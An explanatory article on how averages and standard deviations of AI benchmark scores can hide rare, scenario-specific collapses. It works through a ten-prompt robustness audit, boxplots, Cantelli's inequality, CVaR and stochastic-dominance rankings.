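# Score distributions in AI evaluation: rare failures and collapses that averages and standard deviations can hide

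## Score distributions and the numbers used to summarise them

A benchmark for AI models is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers usually publish the result as one number, the percentage of correct answers, and use it to rank models. That number summarises a list of scores for each question, each wording of the instructions and each run of the test. Statisticians call such a list a distribution. Two models with the same average can have very different distributions, and the difference matters to anyone who relies on a model under particular conditions included in that average.

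Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, put thirteen models through three multiple-choice benchmarks under ten system prompts. (A system prompt is the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question.) The prompts left the questions alone and changed the manner of answering: some demanded only the option letter, others brevity or careful checking. GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got these percentages right:

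| System prompt | GPQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 38 | 79 | 47 | 54.67 |
| 01 | 44 | 78 | 49 | 57.00 |
| 02 | 41 | 80 | 47 | 56.00 |
| 03 | 39 | 76 | 45 | 53.33 |
| 04 | 41 | 77 | 45 | 54.33 |
| 05 | 41 | 82 | 47 | 56.67 |
| 06 | 47 | 80 | 46 | 57.67 |
| 07 | 33 | 73 | 44 | 50.00 |
| 08 | 43 | 79 | 43 | 55.00 |
| 09 | 40 | 75 | 45 | 53.33 |

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, TruthfulQA of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro of questions from many academic fields.

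The mean of the last column is 54.80. The standard deviation is 2.25 points, which is the square root of 45.6 divided by nine, where 45.6 is the sum of the squared distances from the mean and nine is one less than the number of scores. Prompt 07 accounts for just over half of the 45.6. Without it, the standard deviation would be 1.58 and the mean 55.33. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth scores in order, is 54.83 and would hardly change if prompt 07 were removed.

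A reader who has only the figures 54.80 and 2.25 cannot recover any of this, because the same figures could also come from a model whose score moved a couple of points up or down under every prompt.

### Items, scenarios and runs

An item is a single question or task. A scenario is one condition under which someone tests the model, such as system prompt 07. A run is one pass through the test, or one attempt at a task. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a second run under identical conditions can produce different answers.

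The scorer is whatever turns an answer into a score. Song and colleagues used a program that looked for the chosen option in the model's reply and compared it with the answer key. If the program misses the option in a wordy reply, a right answer counts as wrong, and if the key has an error, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. A cluster of very low scores can therefore come from faults in the test. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) picked out 18 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which Llama 3.1 70B was almost always marked wrong although its answers agreed closely with one another. They judged eight of the 18 (44.4%) to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

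A distribution over scenarios shows how much the result depends on conditions. One over items shows which questions the model fails, and one over runs shows whether it would do the same if run again. Averaging at one level can hide variation at another. In the table, GLM-4.5-Air has almost the same average under prompts 00 and 08 (54.67 and 55.00), although its GPQA score is five points higher under prompt 08 and its MMLU-Pro score four points lower.

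The loss is easiest to see between items and runs. Imagine two models that each average 50%. One has an even chance on every question, while the other always answers half the questions correctly and always fails the rest. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that covers both cases. Let $\mu$ be the average chance of a correct answer, $\sigma^2$ the variance of that chance from item to item, $n$ the number of items and $k$ the number of answers per item. The variance of the benchmark score is then

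$$\frac{\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{nk}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The first term comes from chance variation in the answers to each item, and it shrinks with more answers per item. The second comes from differences between items and shrinks only with more items. With a single answer per item ($k=1$), the two $\sigma^2$ terms cancel, which leaves $(\mu-\mu^2)/n$. The coin-flipper and the specialist then have the same expected score and the same error bar, so a tester who asks each question once cannot tell them apart. If the tester asks each question ten times, the coin-flipper's success rates on individual questions will cluster around one half, while the specialist's will be zero or one.

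Real models fall between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from four open models. Most GSM8K questions had success rates near zero or one, but the rates spread across the whole range on MMLU-Pro, the instruction-following test IFEval and the reasoning test MuSR.

Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.6% on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, but its best and worst single runs were 18.6 points apart. If chance affected each problem independently, single runs would have a standard deviation of about one point, and the best and worst of fifty runs would differ by four or five points. Something probably spoiled many answers in the same run, perhaps a formatting fault. Qwen 2.5 7B's best and worst runs on the same problems were 2.3 points apart.

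The effect of a scenario, such as the wording of a prompt, can also depend on the item. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) asked a model to classify each text under 30 rewordings of the same instruction. They measured how much its answers varied on a scale from 0 (always the same class) to 1 (spread evenly over all classes). Of three questions in the class "Person", the model put two mostly in the right class whatever the wording, but its answers for the third moved between classes. An average over items hides the variation on that third question. Errica and colleagues also warn that their per-item values are so far from a bell curve that a standard deviation can give a misleading impression of instability, and they put the standard deviations in an appendix.

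### Reading a boxplot

Song and colleagues supplement their means and standard deviations with boxplots, a common and compact way to show a distribution. John Tukey devised the plot in 1970 for drawing by hand, according to FlowingData's *40 years of boxplots* (2011). The box runs from the lower quartile, below which a quarter of the scores lie, to the upper quartile, above which another quarter lie. A line across the box marks the median, and the length of the box is the interquartile range (IQR).

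The fences lie 1.5 times the IQR beyond each end of the box. The whiskers reach to the furthest scores inside the fences, and any score outside them appears as a separate point. *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the handbook of the US standards agency NIST, classes a point beyond these inner fences as a mild outlier, or as an extreme one if it is more than 3 IQRs from the box. It advises analysts to find out why such a point arose before they consider removing it.

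For GLM-4.5-Air, the default method in the statistics program R puts the quartiles at 53.58 and 56.50, which gives an IQR of 2.92 and a lower fence of 49.21. The score of 50.00 under prompt 07 is just above the fence, so the box plot shows no outliers, only a fairly long lower whisker. NIST's handbook computes quartiles slightly differently, which lowers the fence to 48.21, but the result is the same. One prompt can therefore account for half of the squared variation without being flagged as an outlier.

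The rule can also flag ordinary scores as outliers. *Unifying Boxplots* (Gang, Lin and Tong, 2025) points out that in normally distributed data about 0.7% of points fall outside the fences, whatever the sample size. With 5,000 scores, that is about 35 "outliers". Tukey did not use that word for these points; he called them "outside" and, beyond 3 IQRs, "far out". Earlier authors proposed fences that widen as the sample grows. Gang and colleagues add a version whose fences also narrow when many points are extreme and widen when few are.

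The IQR rule for outliers does not work for items marked simply right or wrong. If a model gets 80% of them right, both quartiles and the median equal 1, so the IQR is zero and every wrong answer counts as an outlier.

A more serious limit concerns the inside of the box. Take two invented sets of ten scores:

- 48, 49, 50, 55, 59, 61, 65, 70, 71, 72
- 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 68, 69, 70, 71, 72

If the quartiles are the medians of the lower and upper five scores, both sets have quartiles of 50 and 70, a median of 60, and whiskers that end at 48 and 72, so their boxplots are identical. Yet every score in the second set is at least eight points from the median. In *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017) built six distributions with the same boxplot, some bunched to one side and some concentrated at the edges.

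Other plots avoid this. A dot plot marks every score on a line, and with ten scenarios there is little reason to use anything else. A histogram counts the scores in each interval and suits hundreds of items or runs, though wide intervals can merge two clusters and narrow ones can show clusters that aren't real. A cumulative curve needs no intervals, because it plots the share of results at or below each score. Two clusters appear as two steep climbs with a flat stretch between them, and a rare collapse appears as a small step far to the left of the rest.

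### Three shapes, and the phrase "heavy tail"

Three score patterns matter most when choosing a model. A model may score moderately in every scenario, staying close to its average. Its scores may form two clusters (a bimodal distribution), as when an agent either completes a task or gets almost nowhere, and the mean can then describe a result that hardly ever occurs. Or it may score well in nearly every scenario but drop severely in one or two. Song and colleagues call such drops "scenario-specific collapses" and contrast them with consistently moderate performance at a similar standard deviation. The two standard deviations can match only if the moderate model's scores vary a little in every scenario, because uniform scores would have a standard deviation near zero.

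How much an occasional collapse matters depends on how the system is used. If a person checks every answer, it may do little harm. In a chain of automatic steps, one bad answer can spoil the later steps, so the user has reason to look at the lower tail (the worst 5% or 10% of scores) or at the average of that tail, which risk analysts call conditional value at risk. With ten scenarios, however, the worst 10% is one score. The lowest score in a test is also only the worst among the conditions tested.

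Song and colleagues use "heavy tail" to describe a model that is mostly strong but sometimes collapses. In probability theory the term has a narrower meaning. A quantity $X$ has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly, as $x$ grows, than any exponential $e^{-\lambda x}$ with $\lambda>0$. Extreme values are then likely enough that a few of them can dominate a total. Accuracy cannot have a heavy tail in this sense, because it is bounded between 0% and 100%. The money lost through an error, or the hours spent repairing it, might have one. The distinction matters in practice because the theory of heavy tails concerns how fast probabilities fall far from most of the data, and one low score out of ten is not enough to estimate that.

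### From Anscombe's quartet to random seeds

Concern about summary statistics predates AI benchmarks. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published "Graphs in Statistical Analysis". According to Matejka and Fitzmaurice, he was partly countering the belief that calculations are exact and graphs are rough. He presented four small datasets, now known as Anscombe's quartet, which NIST's *An EDA/Graphics Example* prints in full. Each has eleven pairs of numbers, with a mean of 9 for $x$, a mean of 7.5 for $y$, a correlation of about 0.82 and the same best-fitting line. When plotted, the first set is a loose cloud around a line and the second is a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line, but the point at $x=13$ has a $y$ value of 12.74, where its neighbours suggest about 8.5. In the fourth, ten points share the same $x$ value, and one distant point determines the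 whole slope.

Anscombe never explained how he had made his datasets. Matejka and Fitzmaurice published a general method. Their program moves points of an existing dataset slightly at random and keeps a change only if the chosen statistics stay the same to two decimal places. It favours changes that bring the points closer to a target shape, but early on it accepts some that do not, to avoid getting stuck. After 200,000 rounds, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, it had turned a shapeless cloud of 182 points into a recognisable figure. They also started from the "Datasaurus", Alberto Cairo's scatter plot of a dinosaur, and turned it into other pictures with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. The method also worked when they held medians and interquartile ranges fixed instead, so switching to more robust summaries does not solve the problem. Van Wageningen, Telea and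 Mchedlidze (2026) reuse Matejka and Fitzmaurice's title and extend the idea to the scores that rate how well a two-dimensional plot preserves complex data.

Artificial datasets prove that such shapes are possible but don't show how often they occur. In machine learning, the first evidence of how often they occur came from training. A program that trains a neural network uses random numbers, for instance to choose the network's initial settings, and a number called the seed determines their sequence. Training with a new seed produces a different model, whereas rerunning a finished model only varies that model's answers.

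Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, trained 50,000 networks to label words in sentences, for example as names of people or places. For two then-recent systems, changing only the random seed shifted the score by one percentage point, enough to make the same system look either state of the art or mediocre. They proposed comparing whole distributions of scores from repeated training runs. The companion study, *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2017), reported a gap of up to 8.23 points between networks that differed only in their seed.

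Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, had the same problem, but worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) documents high variance between seeds and calls for many trials in any comparison. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points to a case in which ten runs of one algorithm, split into two groups of five, could produce average learning curves that seemed to come from different algorithms. All the papers reviewed in the 2017 study, its own included, had used five seeds or fewer.

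Using more seeds makes an average more reliable, but the average can still describe the scores poorly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer sums than those in their training data. At many model sizes the scores formed two clusters, one for models that had learned to handle longer sums and one for models that had not. As model size increased, the share of successful seeds and the mean score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from failure to success at one particular size.

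Training a large model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by randomly resetting the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, in 80 different ways and training each version further. When 10% of the new training text came from MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, one cluster of versions scored near zero because they did not produce valid answers. The other cluster scored 25%, the level of guessing, or better. When more than 20% of the text came from MMLU, all 80 versions scored around 25% or higher.

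Marking answers only as right or wrong can create such a split by itself, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the probability that each version assigned to the correct answer. The two clusters remained, and in a test for departure from a single peak, the probability of so clear a split arising by chance was less than one in a thousand.

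## Mathematical results: what a mean and a standard deviation leave open

Suppose a tester puts two models through ten scenarios. Model A scores 83 in nine of them and 53 in the tenth. Model B scores 89 in five and 71 in the other five. Both average 80. Nine of Model A's scores lie 3 points above that average and one lies 27 below, so the squared distances add up to 81 + 729 = 810. Each of Model B's ten scores lies 9 points from the average, and that also makes 810. Dividing by ten gives both models a variance of 81 and a standard deviation of 9. (For GLM-4.5-Air the divisor was nine, because its ten prompts were a sample of possible prompts. Here the ten scenarios stand for all the conditions of interest.)

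| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 9 | 9 |
| Lowest score | 53 | 71 |
| Median | 83 | 80 |
| Quartiles | 83 and 83 | 71 and 89 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 18 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 53 | 71 |

The boxplots look very different. Model A's box is a line at 83, with a separate point at 53. Model B's box runs from 71 to 89, with no whiskers or outliers and a median line at 80. Model B never scores 80, and the median falls there only because it is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores. A reader who took it for a typical result would be off by nine points in every scenario.

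Which model is better depends on what counts as failure. If the pass mark is 60, Model A fails once and Model B never does. If the pass mark is 75, Model A still fails once, but Model B fails five times.

When two models have equal standard deviations, neither is "tighter" by that measure, although Song and colleagues' contrast between occasional collapses and consistently moderate performance can suggest that the moderate one is. If tightness instead means how closely most of the scores cluster, the tighter one is Model A, the model with the collapse, since nine of its ten scores are identical. Model C, which scores 79 in five scenarios and 81 in the other five, is both tight and moderate. Its mean is also 80, but its standard deviation is 1, so the mean and standard deviation are enough to distinguish it from the others.

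### How much variance a collapse adds

Let a model score $m$ in most scenarios and $\Delta$ points less in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. Its mean is $m-\varepsilon\Delta$. The collapsed scores lie $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ below the mean and the others lie $\varepsilon\Delta$ above it, so the variance is

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta^2+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2\Delta^2=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2.$$

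For Model A, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\Delta$ is 30, which gives 0.09 × 900 = 81, the whole of its variance.

If the ordinary scores have variance $s^2$, the total variance becomes $(1-\varepsilon)s^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. With the total fixed at 81, a deeper collapse leaves less variance for the other scores. If one scenario in ten collapses by 20 points, the other nine scores have a standard deviation of about 7, but if it collapses by 30 points, they must all be equal.

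The formula also applies to real scores. GLM-4.5-Air averaged 50.00 under prompt 07 and 55.33 under the other nine prompts, a drop of 5.33 points. The drop accounts for 0.09 × 5.33², or about 2.6, of the variance of 4.56 (calculated by dividing by ten). That 56% share is slightly more than the prompt's own squared distance from the mean contributes, because the low score also moves the mean away from the average of the other nine.

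Rarer collapses are harder to notice. The table shows the effect of a 60-point drop at three frequencies. The values in the last column apply when the remaining scores have a standard deviation of 9.

| Share of scenarios | Fall in the mean | Standard deviation from the collapse alone | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 19.9 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 1.9 | 9.2 |

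As a collapse becomes rarer, its effect on the mean shrinks in proportion to its frequency, while the standard deviation it produces shrinks only with the square root of the frequency. The standard deviation is therefore more sensitive to rare collapses than the mean. In a model whose scores are otherwise almost constant, a collapse in one scenario per thousand produces a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which would stand out. But variances add, not standard deviations, so if the model's scores already have a standard deviation of 9 points, the same collapse raises it by only 0.2, which nobody would notice.

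### Cantelli's inequality

How bad can the worst scores be if the mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 9? An inequality named after Francesco Paolo Cantelli, who published it in 1928, gives the exact answer. For any score $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any $k>0$,

$$P(X\le\mu-k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a short proof. Let $Z$ be the number of standard deviations by which a score falls short of the mean, so that $Z$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The quantity

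$$\left(\frac{1+kZ}{1+k^2}\right)^2$$

is at least 1 whenever $Z\ge k$, and it is never negative. Its average is therefore at least as large as the probability that $Z\ge k$. The average of $(1+kZ)^2$ is $1+k^2$, and dividing by $(1+k^2)^2$ leaves $1/(1+k^2)$.

The two sides are equal only if the quantity is always 1 or 0, so $Z$ can only be $k$ or $-1/k$. For $k=3$, these values correspond to scores of 53, three standard deviations below the mean, and 83, a third of a standard deviation above it. The score of 53 has probability 10%. This distribution is Model A, and no other distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts as much as 10% of its scores at or below 53. A normal distribution puts about 0.13% there, roughly 75 times less. Anyone who assumes that "80 ± 9" describes a normal distribution may therefore underestimate the risk of such a collapse by a factor of up to about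 75.

Model B also reaches the bound, but closer to the mean. Half its scores lie one standard deviation below the mean, where the bound is $1/(1+1^2) = 1/2$.

By this inequality, the lowest of ten scores can't lie more than three standard deviations below the mean, because it accounts for at least a tenth of the scores. In a small audit of ten scenarios, a tester who flags only scores more than three standard deviations from the mean will therefore never flag anything, however severe the collapse.

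Still, the standard deviation does carry information. With a mean of 80 alone, up to 43% of scenarios could score 53, provided the rest scored 100. Adding the standard deviation cuts that to 10%. Further assumptions about shape cut it again, and Ion and colleagues collect the bounds. For scores at least three standard deviations below the mean they are:

| Assumption about the distribution | Largest possible share |
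|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Symmetric | 5.6% |
| One peak | 4.4% |
| Symmetric with one peak | 2.5% |

They were interested in manufacturing, where such a bound gives the largest possible share of products outside specification. They call the assumption of one peak natural there. That assumption is wrong for a model whose scores collapse in a specific scenario, because the collapsed scores form a small separate peak.

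Zhao, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information*, turn the question round and ask how low a given percentile can be. For the percentile that cuts off the worst fraction $\alpha$, the lowest possible value is

$$\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}},$$

and the highest, which a model can approach without reaching, is $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. With a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 9, the tenth percentile can lie anywhere from 53 to just under 83. The fifth can lie anywhere from 41 to 82. For the first percentile the formula gives a negative number, which no percentage score can reach, so there the limit of zero takes over. A model with these two summary figures could score zero in 1% of scenarios and average 80.8 in the others, with a standard deviation of about 4 among them. By Cantelli's inequality it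 could not score zero in more than 1.25%.

A tester could also publish the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 3 for a normal distribution, 8.11 for Model A and 1 for Model B. No distribution has a kurtosis below 1, and only an even split between two values reaches it, so a reader who knew Model B's mean, standard deviation and kurtosis could reconstruct its score distribution completely. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, worked out the largest possible tail probability given the mean, the variance and an upper limit on kurtosis, using an AI-guided search and a checker that verifies the formulas in exact arithmetic.

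For large shortfalls, if the kurtosis is at most $\kappa$, the largest possible share of scores at least $k$ standard deviations below the mean is

$$\frac{\kappa-1}{(k^2-1)^2+\kappa-1}.$$

If kurtosis is at most 3, the limit on the share of scores at least three standard deviations below the mean falls from 10% to 3%. But knowing the kurtosis no longer lowers the limit once $\kappa$ reaches $k^2-1+1/k^2$, which for $k=3$ is 8.11, the same as Model A's kurtosis. Kurtosis also doesn't measure how far a score drops. If nine scores are equal and the tenth is lower, the kurtosis is 8.11 whether the drop is 30 points or half a point. Kurtosis therefore needs to be published with the standard deviation, and with ten scenarios it would be simpler to publish the ten scores.

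### Averaging the worst scores

The most direct remedy is to report the bad results themselves. A percentile is one way to do this, but it can miss a collapse entirely. A model that scores 51.4 in 9% of scenarios and 82.8 in the rest again has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 9, but its tenth percentile is 82.8 because the low scores make up less than 10% of the scenarios. That percentile would be the same even if the low scores were far lower.

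Banks met the same problem with value at risk, their name for a loss percentile. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, point out that it gives the smallest loss among the worst cases, when a bank would more naturally want the average one. Their alternative averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. It is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) mentioned earlier, also known as expected shortfall or tail value at risk (TVaR). For scores, where higher is better,

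$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u\,du,$$

where $q_u$ is the score at percentile level $u$. Papers on finance usually reverse the sign, so that a larger number means a larger loss. For the model in the last paragraph, CVaR at 10% is 54.5, nine parts at 51.4 and one part at 82.8.

Benchmark scores often tie, and ties can distort the average of the lowest scores. Model A's twentieth percentile is 83, so a program that averages every score at or below that value includes all ten scores and returns 80. The correct answer is 68, the mean of the two lowest scores, 53 and 83. Acerbi and Tasche's companion paper, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2001), gives a formula that counts only as many of the tied scores as are needed to make up the chosen fraction.

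Acerbi and Tasche also objected that percentiles can make the risk of a combined system look greater than the sum of the risks of its parts. Suppose two components of a system each lose 60 points in 9% of scenarios, never in the same ones. At the 10% level, neither component shows a loss, but the combined system shows a loss of 60 because it loses 60 points in 18% of scenarios. With CVaR, each component has an average loss of 54 in its worst tenth of scenarios, and the system has 60, which is below the sum of 108. A developer who tests components separately and then joins them has good reason to prefer CVaR.

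CVaR needs a choice of $\alpha$, however, and for Models A and B the choice decides the winner:

| Worst share averaged | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 | 71 | 79 |
| 20% | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| 25% | 71 | 71 | 79 |
| 50% | 77 | 71 | 79 |
| 100% | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Model B does better than Model A below 25%. Model A does better above 25%, until the two are equal again at the overall mean. Model C always does at least as well as both.

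### Stochastic dominance and a ranking of language models

Economists use the term stochastic dominance when one distribution ranks above another whatever threshold or fraction is chosen. A distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, for every threshold, its chance of scoring at or below that threshold is no greater. Anyone who prefers higher scores will then prefer it. Second-order stochastic dominance is a weaker condition that requires only that the CVaR be at least as high for every fraction $\alpha$. Anyone who prefers higher scores and also dislikes risk will then prefer the dominant distribution.

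Model C has second-order dominance over both Model A and Model B. It does not have first-order dominance over either, because both sometimes score above 81, its highest score. Neither Model A nor Model B has first-order or second-order dominance over the other, so two careful users may disagree about which is better, and no summary statistic can settle the question.

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to AI evaluation. They also object to the common practice of subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, because the result can contradict stochastic dominance. For example, one model might score 50 in all ten scenarios, while another scores 50 in nine and 100 in the tenth. The second model is never worse, but its mean is 55 and its standard deviation is 15, so mean minus standard deviation is 40, compared with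 50 for the first model. This happens because the standard deviation treats scores above the mean the same as scores equally far below it. For Models A and B, mean minus standard deviation is 71 in both cases.

Nitsure and colleagues list the average shortfall below the mean, with scores above the mean counted as zero shortfall, among the measures consistent with second-order dominance. It is 2.7 points for Model A and 4.5 for Model B, so Model A is safer by this measure, but Model B is safer by CVaR at 10%. The two measures can disagree because consistent measures have to agree only when one model dominates the other.

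Full dominance is rare in practice, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how close one model comes to dominating another. For each pair of models, they compare running totals of their scores, added from worst to best. They square the gap between the two totals at each point and compute what share of the summed squares comes from points where the first model is behind. The share is 0 if the first model fully dominates and 1 if the second does. They then rank the models by their average share over all opponents, lowest first, and repeat the calculation on 1,000 resampled versions of the data to judge whether the differences are more than noise.

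Their main test used about 5,000 instructions from the MixInstruct dataset, with answers from twelve models. The researchers scored each answer against a reference answer using eight automatic metrics. To combine the scores, they converted each one to a relative position among all the models' answers and took a geometric mean.

They then compared their ranking with one by mean win rate, which public leaderboards used at the time. A win rate measures how often a model beats others, but not by how much. Flan-T5, a model from Google, came sixth by mean win rate and last under relative second-order dominance. StableLM fell from eighth to eleventh. None of the other ten moved by more than two places, and Open Assistant came first in both rankings. When the answers were scored by ChatGPT instead of the automatic metrics, second-order dominance put Flan-T5 eleventh and StableLM twelfth, so their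 low ranks do not seem to be an artifact of the automatic metrics.

Most of Flan-T5's fall came from comparing whole distributions instead of counting wins. It already ranked eleventh under relative first-order dominance, which gives the worst scores no special weight, and the emphasis on bad results accounts only for the drop from there to last place. Nitsure and colleagues attribute the fall to Flan-T5's many very low scores, which a win rate does not register, but this explains only part of it.

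A second test scored five models on whether they continued a text in a toxic way. This test allowed a comparison between second-order dominance and mean minus standard deviation, and the differences were small. When the prompts were harmless and the models were scored on attacks against identity groups, mean minus standard deviation ranked Llama 2 7B first and MPT 30B second, and second-order dominance reversed them. All the models in both tests date from 2023 or earlier, so the rankings are only of historical interest.

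The softer version of dominance can also favour a model with a collapse, even though its inventors call it risk-aware. Applied directly to the scores of Models A and B, it ranks Model A, the one with the collapse, first, because Model A is behind only in the worst quarter of the distribution, which contributes about 11% of the squared gap. Users concerned about the worst tenth of scores are better served by examining those scores directly.

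Later researchers have mostly taken up the CVaR part. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that most generated text is unremarkable and the harm is in the tail, so it uses CVaR to measure the risk. It treats CVaR as one of a family of weighted averages of percentiles. The mean weights all percentiles equally, CVaR spreads the weight evenly over the tail, and a single-percentile measure puts all the weight on one percentile. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calls the average of the worst tenth the standard statistic for the size of a tail, and asks whether the tail index, which describes how fast a tail decays, adds anything to it.

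### Collapses that a test never meets

None of these statistics can register a collapse that did not occur in the test. If a collapse affects a fraction $p$ of scenarios and a tester draws $n$ of them at random, the chance of missing it altogether is $(1-p)^n$. (The same multiplication gives pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts.)

| Share of scenarios affected | Chance that ten scenarios all miss it | Scenarios needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
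|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The last column is close to three divided by the share. A tester who finds no collapse in ten random scenarios can rule out only collapse rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

A single observed collapse gives only a rough idea of how common collapses are. If one occurs in ten random scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. The published mean and standard deviation also depend heavily on which scenarios are drawn. Suppose Model A's scores are representative of a large population of scenarios, one in ten of which triggers the collapse, and many testers each run this same model on ten random scenarios. About 35% of them would see no collapse and report a mean of 83 with a standard deviation of zero. Another 39% would see one collapse and report 80 and 9,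 and about 19% would see two and report 77 and 12.

The calculation assumes random draws, but testers seldom choose scenarios at random. Ten system prompts that one researcher wrote in an afternoon may resemble one another and so cover a narrower range of situations than ten random ones. A tester who deliberately looks for failures may find a rare collapse much sooner, but then the share of bad scenarios in the test no longer estimates the share in use. If a company will only ever run a model under ten fixed prompts and has tested all ten, it has covered every scenario, though results still vary by chance between runs.

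### Bounded scores and heavy tails

A percentage score cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense given earlier, because it cannot go below 0 or above 100. This is true even of Model A, whose scores have high kurtosis. Kurtosis depends on how far a model's scores lie from their mean, while a heavy tail requires losses that can grow without limit.

Because scores must fall between 0 and 100, a single result in a ten-scenario test can move the average by at most ten points. A model with a mean of 80 cannot have a standard deviation above 40, and it reaches 40 only if every score is 0 or 100. Financial losses have no such limits, so one loss can outweigh thousands of others. Methods that insurers developed for floods or market crashes therefore do not automatically apply to accuracy scores.

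Whether a score distribution appears to have a heavy tail can depend on the scale. Nitsure and colleagues described "fat" left tails in their toxicity scores, which were the negative logarithm of a toxicity probability. On that scale, harmless texts can score arbitrarily high, but the most toxic text possible scores zero, so the left tail is bounded and "fat" describes it only loosely. Zhou fitted tails to toxicity probabilities from a different classifier, and the first fits indicated very heavy tails in four models. The probabilities could not exceed 1, and the most toxic texts had piled up just below that limit. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the fits no longer indicated heavy tails.

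## A prompt audit in detail: thirteen models under ten system prompts

The GLM-4.5-Air scores come from *CreditAudit*, which Song and colleagues published in February 2026 for people who choose a model for a product and then keep changing the product around it. Developers reword the system prompt, ask for a different output format or add a step in which the model checks its own answer. *CreditAudit* measures how much a model's score moves under these ordinary changes. Its ten prompt templates contain nothing designed to trick a model or lower its accuracy.

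### Scores, fluctuation and grades

For each benchmark, the researchers gave every model the same subset of questions under every template, so a difference between two templates cannot come from easier questions. They wrote three versions of each template in matching styles, one per benchmark, so the text of template 07 differs between MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

The score $S_{m,t}$ of model $m$ under template $t$ is the plain average of its three accuracy percentages. With $T=10$ templates, Song and colleagues report a mean and a "fluctuation", which is the ordinary standard deviation:

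$$\mu_m=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_{m,t},\qquad \sigma_m=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{m,t}-\mu_m\right)^2}.$$

Each model then gets a grade based on its σ, on a scale modelled on credit ratings. The quarter of models with the lowest σ get AAA, the next quarter AA, the next A and the last BBB. The cut-offs for the thirteen models were 1.30, 1.57 and 2.04. The models come from Google, Meta and five Chinese companies, and all date from 2024 or 2025.

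| Model | Grade | Mean | σ | σ on GPQA | σ on TruthfulQA | σ on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | AAA | 70.77 | 0.63 | 1.91 | 2.72 | 1.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AAA | 80.13 | 0.72 | 2.67 | 1.51 | 1.25 |
| Seed-1.6 | AAA | 81.87 | 1.24 | 2.53 | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | AAA | 59.13 | 1.30 | 2.15 | 3.40 | 2.90 |
| Qwen3-235B | AA | 62.30 | 1.43 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 2.71 |
| GLM-4.5 | AA | 66.80 | 1.51 | 3.77 | 3.45 | 3.84 |
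| Kimi K2 | AA | 63.97 | 1.57 | 2.33 | 1.90 | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A | 58.53 | 1.79 | 4.39 | 3.53 | 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A | 57.13 | 1.81 | 3.59 | 1.58 | 3.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | A | 52.20 | 2.04 | 3.27 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | BBB | 30.17 | 2.09 | 4.03 | 3.33 | 4.92 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | BBB | 54.80 | 2.25 | 3.74 | 2.69 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | BBB | 67.27 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 2.81 | 11.07 |

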